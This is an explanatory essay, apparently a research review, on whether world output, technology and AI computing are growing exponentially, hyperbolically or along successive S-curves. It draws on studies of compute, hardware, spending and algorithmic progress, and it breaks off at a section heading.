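In the richest countries, however, that growth has been steady. Income per person in the United States has risen by a little under 2% a year on average since about 1900, while electricity, cars and computers came into wide use. Growth in world output did speed up for a time. The historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew by about 2% a year in the decades before the First World War and by nearly 5% between 1950 and 1973, when Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States. Since then it has grown by about 3% a year.

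A much longer view can give a very different impression. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. A plague that kills a third of the population affects output for generations, so Roodman used a random process in which expected growth depends on the current level of output and each shock carries over into later output. Earlier studies had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated each departure from it as a separate error. Roodman estimated from the data how strongly the level of output drives growth, so the result could have been steady exponential growth.

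Roodman's fitted model showed faster-than-exponential growth. When Roodman ran it forward from 2019, output almost always became infinite, with 2047 as the median date. Roodman did not take this literally. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the modeled economy could also collapse. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than its recent history suggests.

Twentieth-century growth fits a hyperbola badly. On a smooth hyperbola that ends in 2047, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left, whatever the exponent. It would therefore have risen more than fivefold between 1900 and 2019, as the time left fell from 147 years to 28. Actual growth rose from about 2% to about 3%. The acceleration in Roodman's data mostly happened before 1900, largely while Kremer's loop was still intact. Whether AI could close the loop again by doing researchers' work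 is a separate question.

William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), where a singularity means growth that speeds up without limit because of computing. Whether this happens depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs, above all labour. If they replace labour easily, firms use more and more computing as it gets cheaper, and capital owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Output then accelerates, because investment can expand capital much faster than the workforce grows. If computers are a poor substitute, the tasks they can't do take up a growing share of spending and hold growth back.

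This gave Nordhaus several things to test, including whether productivity growth and capital's share of income were rising. Most of the tests failed. Productivity growth had slowed, for example. Capital's share had risen, but so slowly that the singularity would be a century or more away. The tests are a good way to look for an acceleration before it is obvious in total output, but Nordhaus's data predate today's AI systems, so the results need updating.

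### Was there ever a hyperbola?

Ben Garfinkel raised a more basic objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Figures for the distant past are mostly guesswork, and Garfinkel argued that they can't show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or a few long periods of exponential growth with jumps between them. In the second case, the farming and industrial revolutions would be separate events with no law connecting them.

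Published estimates of world population in the year 1 differ by more than a factor of two, from about 170 million to 400 million. Our World in Data estimates that the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 595 million in 1700.

| Population in the year 1 | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 | Growth per year, 1 to 1700 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.074% |
| 400 million | 0.046% | 0.023% |

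Growth doubled after the year 1 if we use the low estimate, but halved if we use the high one. Estimates of ancient economic output are even less certain, since they are largely based on estimates of population.

Defenders of the hyperbola can reply that the evidence since 1700 is much better and still shows a rising growth rate. Yakovenko finds that population followed a hyperbola closely from 1700 to 2000. The curve also has a mechanism behind it, whereas a series of jumps needs a separate explanation for each jump's timing and size.

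But Yakovenko's results also support Garfinkel's view. No single hyperbola fits the whole record. Growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponential until about 1700, when the pace of increase quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes that jump to industry and fossil fuels. The smooth rise afterwards does not prove that each country followed a hyperbola. If countries move from slow to fast growth one after another, the world total will accelerate for as long as industrialisation is spreading.

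Even if past growth accelerated in jumps, it could accelerate again. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modeled world output as three periods of exponential growth, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing on the order of a hundred times faster than the one before. He took this as weak evidence that a fourth period could begin within a century, with the economy doubling in days.

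## Do technologies follow S-curves, one after another?

Hanson's model, in which one period of growth replaces another, resembles a common account of how technology advances. A new technology improves slowly at first, then quickly, then hardly at all, until a successor takes over and the pattern repeats. If successors keep arriving, overall progress can keep accelerating even though each technology levels off.

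### Adoption and performance

A technology's S-curve may describe its adoption or its performance. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use the technology, which can't exceed 100%. Performance is what the technology can do, such as how much data a disk stores per square inch, or how much it can do per dollar. Some measures of performance have no ceiling in sight, but others do have one. For example, a lamp can't turn more than 100% of its electricity into light.

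Adoption can follow an S-curve while performance per dollar grows exponentially. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, show that the exponential can even produce the S-curve. Suppose a new product starts at B times the price of an established one and gets cheaper at a constant rate d, while the old price stays put. Let s be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch: with s = 3, a 1% price cut raises the new product's sales by about 3% relative to the old product's. If buyers would split evenly at equal prices, the new product's share of sales is:

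S = 1/(1 + B^s e^(−sdt))

This is a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of sd. If the new product starts at ten times the old price and gets cheaper by 10% a year, then with s = 3 it begins with 0.1% of sales. It reaches 10% after 16 years, 50% after 23 years, when the prices are equal, and 90% after 30 years. Adoption passes its inflection point in year 23, but the price falls at the same rate throughout. So adoption can level off while the technology is still improving as fast as before.

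### How single technologies improve

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested whether performance itself follows an S-curve. They tracked 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, computer memory, monitors and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best product on sale, judged by the feature that mattered most to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps. They set aside the last five years of data, fitted several models to the earlier data and compared the models' forecasts with what happened.

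| Model | Median forecast error, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 |
| No change for five years | 0.24 |
| Logistic | 0.27 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

Forecasts that assumed no change were more accurate than those from any smooth curve. The best forecasts came from the team's own model, Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat and then jumps. In the fitted model, incandescent lamps improve by about 12% at a time, with nearly twenty years between steps, while magnetic storage improves by about 42% every fifteen months. When the team added information such as the number of competing technologies, the model's median error fell to 0.13, compared with about 0.3 for the logistic and the exponential.

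Some technologies can go twenty years between steps, so a five-year test is short and favours the assumption of no change. The results are therefore a good reason not to use smooth curves for short forecasts, but they provide little evidence about whether a technology eventually reaches a ceiling.

A technology's progress often resumes after a flat stretch. A new technology also doesn't always stay ahead once it overtakes an old one. Liquid crystal monitors first overtook cathode ray tubes in resolution in 1996, but the tubes regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001.

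### Trends in cost

Costs give a smoother picture. If the cost of something falls by a constant percentage each year, the amount a dollar buys grows exponentially.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such trends hold. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs fell by 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors and 2% for American milk. For each technology, they made forecasts from a series of past dates by extending the average change over the previous five years. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

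In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and the shocks don't fade. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend. With m = 5, the terms are 1 and 0.2 for a forecast one year ahead, but 20 and 80 for a forecast twenty years ahead. Most of the error in a long forecast therefore comes from getting the trend slightly wrong.

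Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for some correlation between successive shocks, the forecast errors for very different technologies fitted a single distribution. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5% chance that the price would be no lower in 2030 than in 2013.

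Cost trends can clearly last for decades, but this is weaker evidence against S-curves than it may seem. Many of the records cover only 10 to 20 years, and a logistic curve far below its ceiling is nearly exponential for that long. The method also re-estimates the trend from the latest five changes, so its forecasts adjust when a trend slowly bends. Finally, Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had.

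A rival rule, Wright's law, links cost to production instead of time, with cost falling by a fixed percentage whenever the total number of units ever made doubles. In 2013 Nagy and colleagues compared the two rules on a very similar set of technologies. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their result that Wright's law forecast best, with the exponential trend close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and forecasts from the two rules usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts.

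The two rules are hard to separate because they predict the same thing when total production grows exponentially, as it often has. Their predictions diverge when adoption levels off. Suppose a factory has made a million units and keeps making a million a year. Its total doubles by the end of year 1, and again by the end of years 3, 7 and 15. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls more and more slowly, and the amount a dollar buys grows by less each year. So if Wright's law is right, a saturated market can end acceleration in performance per dollar, unless the lower price creates new uses.

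### The airspeed record

A chain of technologies can stop, as it did with the speed record for aircraft. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the record rose through three or four generations of engines, including propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each generation until it approached its limits, and then a better one replaced it. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough economic or regulatory reason to develop a successor.

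An American SR-71 reconnaissance plane set that record in 1976. Faster flight was physically possible, since the X-15, an experimental rocket plane, had reached about 7,270 km/h in 1967. The chain ended because the next technology was not worth its cost. Doubling the speed of an eight-hour flight saves four hours, but doubling it again saves only two, while fuel, heat and noise become harder to deal with.

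### What a chain of S-curves adds up to

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, describe a chain as a sum of logistic curves, which they apply to the number of notable AI systems:

y(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − tᵢ)/wᵢ))

Here a₀ is the starting level, aᵢ is the amount that curve i adds, tᵢ is its midpoint and wᵢ sets how long the curve takes. The total's path depends on the size of the gains and the spacing of the midpoints. The table shows four possibilities for a quantity that starts at 1 and takes five years for the first step.

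| Each new curve | Time each step takes | Average path | Level after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 9 | Always 5 years | Straight line | 37 |
| Multiplies the level by 10 | 25% longer each time | Slower than exponential | About 1,000 |
| Multiplies the level by 10 | Always 5 years | Exponential | 10,000 |
| Multiplies the level by 10 | 20% shorter each time | Hyperbolic, infinite after 25 years | About 10 million |

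If successive technologies add equal gains at equal intervals, growth does not accelerate on average, however steep each S-curve is. For steady exponential growth, each technology must add ten times as much as the one before.

A tenfold gain every five years averages 58% a year, or a doubling every 18 months. But growth is far from steady within each five-year period. In the example below, each curve takes about two years to go from 10% to 90% of its gain.

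| Year | Level | Increase over the year | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | | |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 35% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 140% |
| 3 | 7.6 | 4.2 | 122% |
| 4 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 27% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 6 | 14.3 | 3.7 | 35% |
| 7 | 34.2 | 20.0 | 140% |
| 8 | 75.9 | 41.7 | 122% |
| 9 | 96.6 | 20.6 | 27% |
| 10 | 105.4 | 8.9 | 9% |

By year 5, the yearly increase has shrunk twice in a row and growth is down to 9%. An observer could correctly conclude that the current technology is almost exhausted, but would be wrong to expect the total to level off. Absolute acceleration changes sign twice in every five-year period, even though the total grows exponentially over several periods.

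Absolute acceleration can continue on average even when new technologies arrive more and more slowly. If every step is tenfold, each adds ten times as much as the last, so the average yearly increase keeps growing as long as each step takes less than ten times as long as the one before. The average growth rate, however, starts to fall as soon as the steps begin to take longer.

### Does the chain itself speed up?

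The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks the intervals get shorter. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argues that each "paradigm", or general approach to a problem, provides exponential growth until it runs out of potential and a new paradigm replaces it. He says progress speeds up because people use the best tools from one stage to build the next, and because success attracts more money and effort. The growth rate therefore rises, which he calls "double" exponential growth.

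Kurzweil estimates that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will therefore contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. He gets this figure by applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is closer to 15,000 years.

If each shift multiplies performance by the same factor, the logarithm of performance then grows exponentially, and performance stays finite at every date. Performance would reach infinity only if the intervals between shifts shrank so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in the last row of the first table above. Kurzweil agrees that growth rates would stay finite and uses the word "singularity" for change too rapid for people today to follow.

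Data collected by Sood and colleagues give some support for a quickening pace. Technologies introduced later tended to improve faster, with a correlation of over 0.6 between the date of introduction and the logarithm of the growth rate. But the older technologies include lamps and batteries, while the later ones include fibre optics and wireless data links, so the trend may partly reflect a change in what people were inventing. The trend is much less clear within single markets. Magnetic storage, the oldest computer memory technology, improved faster than its newer rivals, and the newest of the three battery technologies improved slowest.

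Kurzweil applies his law to technology as a whole, not to every measure of performance, so the stalled airspeed record doesn't refute it. But this makes the law hard to test, because there is no agreed unit for total technological progress, and anyone counting paradigm shifts has to decide which ones matter.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who has fitted logistic curves to thousands of historical records, also expects one S-curve to follow another. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), he calculates that the succession is smoothest when the new curve is 3% complete as the old one reaches about 90%. If both curves are logistic and equally steep, the time between their midpoints is then about 1.3 times the time each takes to go from 10% to 90%.

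But Modis also thinks that a cascade of small S-curves can form one large S-curve. Each new technology then adds more than the one before until the middle of the large curve, and less after that. Jin and colleagues mention that Modis has also fitted a logistic curve to 28 milestones in history. The rate of change on such a curve peaks at the midpoint, so the overall pace of change must eventually decline, whereas Kurzweil expects it to keep rising.

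The evidence for these large curves can be thin. Modis draws one for classical music that rises from the fifteenth century and flattens in the twentieth, but supports it only with qualitative arguments. Lists of milestones also depend on what the compiler selects, and a compiler who includes a larger number of recent events will find a faster pace.

### A fixed number of technologies

Technologies may build on one another instead of replacing one another. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) therefore multiply S-curves instead of adding them. Their example is training a language model to reason, which increases what the underlying model can already do. They also fit a multiplicative model to AI data, but their Theorem 3.1 applies to any product of evenly spaced logistic curves.

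Let L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at x = 0. With n technologies whose midpoints are α apart, where α is at least 2, overall performance at time x is:

f(x) = L(x − α) × L(x − 2α) × … × L(x − nα)

The theorem divides the history of f into three phases. Until x = 0, f grows roughly like e^(nx), which is exponential with a growth rate of n. After the last midpoint, at x = nα, f is between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In the middle phase it is approximately:

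f(x) ≈ exp(−(α/2)(n − x/α)²)

The derivative of the logarithm of this expression is n − x/α. Under this approximation, the growth rate falls linearly from n to zero, and proportional acceleration is −1/α.

The theorem's formal bounds are too loose to prove this. With α = 5 and three midpoints still to come, the upper bound on f is about 65 million times the lower one, which leaves room for many different paths. But the growth rate can be worked out exactly. The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors, and for each logistic factor here, that is the share of its ceiling still unused:

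g = [1 − L(x − α)] + [1 − L(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − L(x − nα)]

If the midpoints are well separated, g is roughly the number of technologies still far below their ceilings. With four technologies, it starts near 4 and drops to about 3, 2, 1 and finally 0 as they approach their ceilings one by one. It never rises, just as on a single logistic curve.

Because y''/y = g' + g², the yearly increases keep growing as long as g² is larger than the rate at which the growth rate g is falling. With α = 5, g falls fastest around each midpoint, at about 0.25 per unit of time. At the first midpoint g is about 3.5, so g² is about 12, and at the third g² is still 2.25. At the last midpoint g is about 0.5, so g² is about 0.25 and just offsets the fall. Absolute acceleration therefore continues until almost exactly the last midpoint, when performance has reached about half its ceiling.

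The growth rate falls steadily because each factor in the theorem starts near zero and grows exponentially from the beginning, so even the last technology contributes fully to growth long before its midpoint. Real technologies may not behave this way. Suppose instead that each technology makes no difference until it arrives, and eventually multiplies performance by 10. Its factor is then 1 + 9L(x − iα), which starts at 1. The growth rate then averages ln 10/α through the middle phase and shows no downward trend until the last technology takes effect.

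Reasoning works in this second way in the model that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data, since it leaves the performance of models without reasoning unchanged. A fixed number of S-curves can therefore produce steady exponential growth almost to the end, with much less warning than one would expect from the theorem.

In either version, growth continues only if new technologies keep arriving. In the theorem's version, a new one has to start each time an old one levels off, just to keep the growth rate constant. Ge and colleagues note that AI breakthroughs have been common over the past decade but that nothing guarantees more, and they say that judging whether to expect another as large as reasoning requires knowledge of the field. For aircraft, such knowledge would have been more useful than the speed record. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* suggests that an engineer could have calculated where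 the last engines would reach their limit, and an economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next ones.

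## Is growth in computing speeding up or slowing down?

Computing has gone through an even longer series of technologies than aircraft engines have. Mechanical calculators gave way to vacuum tubes, then single transistors, then integrated circuits, and the series is still continuing. But since the early 2000s, the percentage growth rate of most hardware measures has fallen. The computing power used for AI has grown much faster than those measures over the same period, mainly because companies have spent more and more on it.

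### Hardware

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that carry out logic) on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised his estimate of the doubling time to two years. This two-year doubling is Moore's law in the strict sense, and it has held for half a century. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, and Nvidia's H100 had 80 billion in 2022.

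People often apply "Moore's law" to other measures of computing, but growth in most of them has slowed. The table gives compound yearly growth rates.

| Measure | Earlier period | Growth per year | Later period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2000 | 40% | 2000–2022 | 41% |
| Clock speed | 1971–2004 | 30% | 2004–2024 | 2.5% |
| Computations per unit of energy | 1946–2000 | 56% | Since 2000 | 31% |
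| Speed of the top-ranked supercomputer | 1993–2013 | 94% | 2013–2024 | 41% |
| Computation per dollar | 1990–2015 | 78% | 2006–2021 | 32% |

Even the growth in transistor counts now comes partly from joining pieces of silicon together. The H100 is about as large as a single piece can be with current chip-printing machines. Nvidia's next design, Blackwell, has 208 billion transistors, but it joins two pieces with 104 billion each. The number of transistors per piece rose by only 30% in the two years between the two designs.

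Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, is the one measure in the table that has clearly passed an inflection point. It rose from 0.74 megahertz in 1971 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, gaining about 0.6 gigahertz a year between 2000 and 2004. Over the next two decades it gained only 0.12 gigahertz a year. The fastest desktop processors now reach 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts, and the H100 runs at under 2. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors also ran at lower voltages, so engineers could pack in more of them and run them faster without producing much more heat per square millimetre. After that, the voltage could not fall much further, because too much current leaked through transistors that were supposed to be off. Total computing speed kept rising because designers used the extra transistors to do more calculations side by side.

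Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a pattern that became known as Koomey's law. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Efficiency grows about 83-fold in a decade at the old pace and about 14-fold at the new one. The growth rate clearly fell, but absolute yearly gains shrink only when the doubling time lengthens by more than 0.69 years per year. The doubling time lengthened by about one year, so the gains would have shrunk only if that whole change had happened within eighteen months.

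Two studies with overlapping periods estimated how fast computation per dollar has grown. In 2015, AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that it had grown tenfold about every four years for 25 years, but that in the last six to eight of those years the pace was closer to tenfold every 10 to 16 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in *Trends in GPU price-performance*, looked at 470 graphics chips, the hardware that most AI runs on, and found that computation per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. That is faster than AI Impacts' recent figure but much slower than its long-run one.

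### Was the long-run trend faster than exponential?

The slowdown is surprising in light of an earlier study. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, examined storage density, transmission speed and calculation speed, along with a cost-based version of each. Five of their six data series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the points that set a new record, and fitted this curve:

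y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Differentiating the equation gives y' = βy^(1−λ), so the feedback exponent k is 1 − λ, and a negative λ means hyperbolic growth. The doubling time then shrinks by a constant amount each year, about 0.07 years if λ = −0.1.

For all six measures, λ was negative and statistically significant. But Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell which faster-than-exponential curve was right. A trend break, with one exponential before some date and another after it, scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. Kurzweil's double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. All the differences were small. The curves lie close together for the years with data but diverge widely afterwards, and the estimated dates when the hyperbolas would reach infinity were too uncertain to mean much.

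Nordhaus concluded in 2007 that computing speed had one major trend break, around the Second World War, when electronic machines began to replace mechanical ones. Unlike a hyperbola, a single break gives no reason to expect growth to speed up again. Nagy and colleagues thought this kind of model would probably forecast badly, because if there can be two trends, there can also be a third.

The later data look like a third, slower trend. On a hyperbola, the growth rate has to keep rising. But on the TOP500 list, which ranks supercomputers on a standard test, the leading machine's speed grew by 94% a year from June 1993 to June 2013, and by 41% a year from then until November 2024, when El Capitan took the lead. This slowdown doesn't contradict the finding that growth sped up over the previous century, but it is a good reason not to extrapolate that acceleration.

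AI companies have built very large machines that they don't enter in the TOP500. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025, faster than the TOP500 record grew even in its best two decades. But the cost of their hardware also grew 1.9-fold a year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 shows that performance per dollar improved 32% a year, the same rate as for graphics chips in general. The largest machines therefore grew faster because spending on them grew faster.

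### The computing that goes into AI

The training compute of an AI model is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) collects estimates for 123 important systems. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the falling price of hardware. After that it doubled about every six months, as researchers found that larger neural networks worked better and companies became willing to pay for them.

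The table combines these results with more recent estimates from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, important systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× |
| Training compute, important systems | 2010–2022 | 4× |
| Training compute, GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 2020–2023 | 4.5× |
| Training compute, GPT-4 to Grok 4 | 2023–2025 | 3.9× |
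| Installed AI computing capacity | 2022–2025 | 3.3× |
| Installed AI computing capacity | Latest year, to late 2026 | 2.6× |

Proportional acceleration was strongly positive around 2010 and has been close to zero since. The small decline from 4.5× to 3.9× means little, because it depends on which models we compare and on Epoch AI's estimates of the compute for GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ operations) and Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶).

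Growth in installed capacity has slowed more, from 3.3-fold a year, which doubles capacity every seven months, to 2.6-fold, which doubles it in nearly nine. The amount added each year is still rising, and would be even if the growth rate were falling much faster. Growth may also pick up again. Epoch AI's *Publications* lists an estimate that the computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by Google's partner Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Another estimate there is that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the latest year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The agent measure also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which can limit how fast a model runs.

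Spending has grown faster than installed capacity at the leading AI companies. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's threefold.

When two quantities grow exponentially at different rates, the growth rate of their total rises, because the faster one makes up a growing share of it. Todd finds this effect in the revenue that helps pay for computing, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about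 tenfold. Much of the apparent acceleration therefore came from Anthropic's growing share of the total, and this effect will end once Anthropic dominates it.

### When spending has to slow down

Spending on AI can't grow faster than the economy forever. If it is now a share s of world output, it will reach a larger share S after ln(S/s)/(g − h) years, where g is the growth rate of spending and h is the growth rate of the economy.

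In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest around $650 billion that year, roughly 60% more than in 2025, mostly in data centres. That would be about 0.5% of world output, which is about $120 trillion. The table assumes the economy grows by 5% a year, including inflation.

| Growth in AI spending per year | Years to reach 2% of world output | Years to reach 10% | Years to reach 100% |
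|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.3 | 7.1 | 12.6 |
| Twofold | 2.2 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Fourfold | 1.0 | 2.2 | 4.0 |

Investment of all kinds, from housing to roads, makes up about a quarter of world output. Even a 10% share for AI would therefore be extraordinary, and AI spending would reach it in about 2033 if it grew 60% a year. Anthropic's spending starts from a lower level, but if it quadrupled every year, it would equal world output in about six years. Faster economic growth would push these dates back, so they depend partly on how AI affects the economy.

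The growth rate of spending must fall, but the yearly increases don't have to shrink. The fastest slowdown from 60% growth to 5% that avoids shrinking them keeps them constant and takes about 18 years. In that time, spending grows almost tenfold and its share of output about fourfold. To keep the share below 10%, the slowdown would have to begin before the share passes about 2.5%, which is less than four years away at the current pace. If it begins later, the yearly increases will have to shrink for a time, even if investors never lose confidence in AI.

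Limits on the supply of electricity and chips could slow growth in computing sooner. Pilz and colleagues found that the power demand of the leading AI machine was doubling every year and had reached 0.3 gigawatts by early 2025. If that continued, one machine would need 9 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as nine large nuclear reactors produce. By about 2036, it would need as much electricity as the entire United States uses now. Chip factories take several years to build, and by 2025 buyers of large gas turbines were waiting years for delivery.

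There are signs that supply is already tight. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. According to Todd, the price of computing had been falling by about 30% a year, but then rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. When supply can't keep up, some of the growth in spending goes to higher prices, so computing power grows more slowly than spending.

None of this has to stop growth before the end of the decade. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, extrapolates the trends in computing, power and data to 2030 and examines what might block them. Epoch AI (2026) summarises the report as finding that each bottleneck can probably be overcome. The limit on spending's share of the economy becomes hard to avoid only after 2030.

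### Better software

The same amount of computing also achieves more each year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents each.

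Cheaper hardware explains only a small part of the fall in the cost of AI. Roodman and Bye say that this cost has been falling six times as fast as the cost of computing. If they are comparing logarithmic rates, computing became about 1.5 times cheaper each year, which leaves a factor of about 8.5 for everything else, including better algorithms and competition between companies. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these two by looking at models that anyone can download and run, where profit margins matter less, and adjusting for falling hardware prices. It finds that prices fell five- to tenfold a year in total, but algorithms contributed only about threefold.

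These estimates depend heavily on the benchmark used. *The Price of Progress* quotes earlier work that found costs falling 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another. Prices can also differ from costs. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, pointed out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be subsidizing some of the fall in prices.

The cost of reaching any one score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. The average decline has stayed near 13-fold a year because models keep reaching new scores, whose costs are still falling fast. Rougher evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021, so the overall decline isn't clearly speeding up or slowing down.

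A related measure is how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given ability is falling. Epoch AI estimates this by comparing the rise in frontier models' abilities with the compute used to train them, and attributing to software whatever compute can't explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, put the gain at about sixfold a year. An earlier study by Epoch AI researchers found a gain of a little under threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. Software progress may have sped up, but the two studies used different methods as well as covering different years.

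In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ in 2023. If training compute had grown fourfold a year from there, a frontier model in early 2026 would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷, at least thirteen times as much as most of these Claude models.

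Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Yet their scores on Anthropic's own capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140 because of improvements in the later stages. Those stages also use computing power, so this example doesn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. But *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification by Anthropic that the 10²⁶ figure covers all stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that the largest Claude models exceed that figure, so Kaplan's statement does not show that growth in the largest training runs has ended.

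Computing remains important. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its top speed, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million. Anthropic spent that much on computing in less than a day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Nearly all of its computing budget must therefore go on other things, such as serving customers and running experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

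### How the inputs combine

Suppose that "effective compute", the computing power behind a model after adjusting for better algorithms, equals spending times hardware performance per dollar times algorithmic efficiency. Because the three inputs are multiplied, their growth rates add up to the total's growth rate, as do their proportional accelerations to the total's. The total can therefore keep growing at a steady rate while one input's growth slows, as long as growth in the other two speeds up by the same total amount.

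| Scenario | Spending | Hardware per dollar | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three grow quickly | 3× | 1.4× | 3× | 12.6× |
| Spending slows, algorithms make up for it | 1.5× | 1.4× | 6× | 12.6× |
| Spending slows, nothing else changes | 1.5× | 1.4× | 3× | 6.3× |
| Spending grows only with the economy | 1.05× | 1.4× | 3× | 4.4× |

The yearly factors are illustrative but in the range of the estimates above. If the yearly factor for spending halves, the one for algorithms has to double to compensate. In the last row, the growth rate of spending has fallen by 96% on a logarithmic scale, but that of effective compute has fallen by only 41%. Effective compute would grow more slowly but still exponentially, so its yearly increases would eventually start getting larger again.

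This calculation treats the inputs as independent, which they probably aren't. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In Davidson's invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. So some apparent algorithmic progress comes from larger training runs, and that part would fade if the runs stopped growing. Researchers also need computing power to test new ideas. A slowdown in spending could therefore slow algorithmic progress too, and bring the growth of effective compute below the 4.4-fold in the last row.

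## Can the inflection point be seen before it arrives?

Fitting an S-curve to the data so far gives an estimate of when a quantity such as computing power or epidemic cases will stop accelerating, and of its ceiling. S-curves often fit past data very well, but they are much worse at forecasting because early data contain little information about the ceiling.

### The damping term

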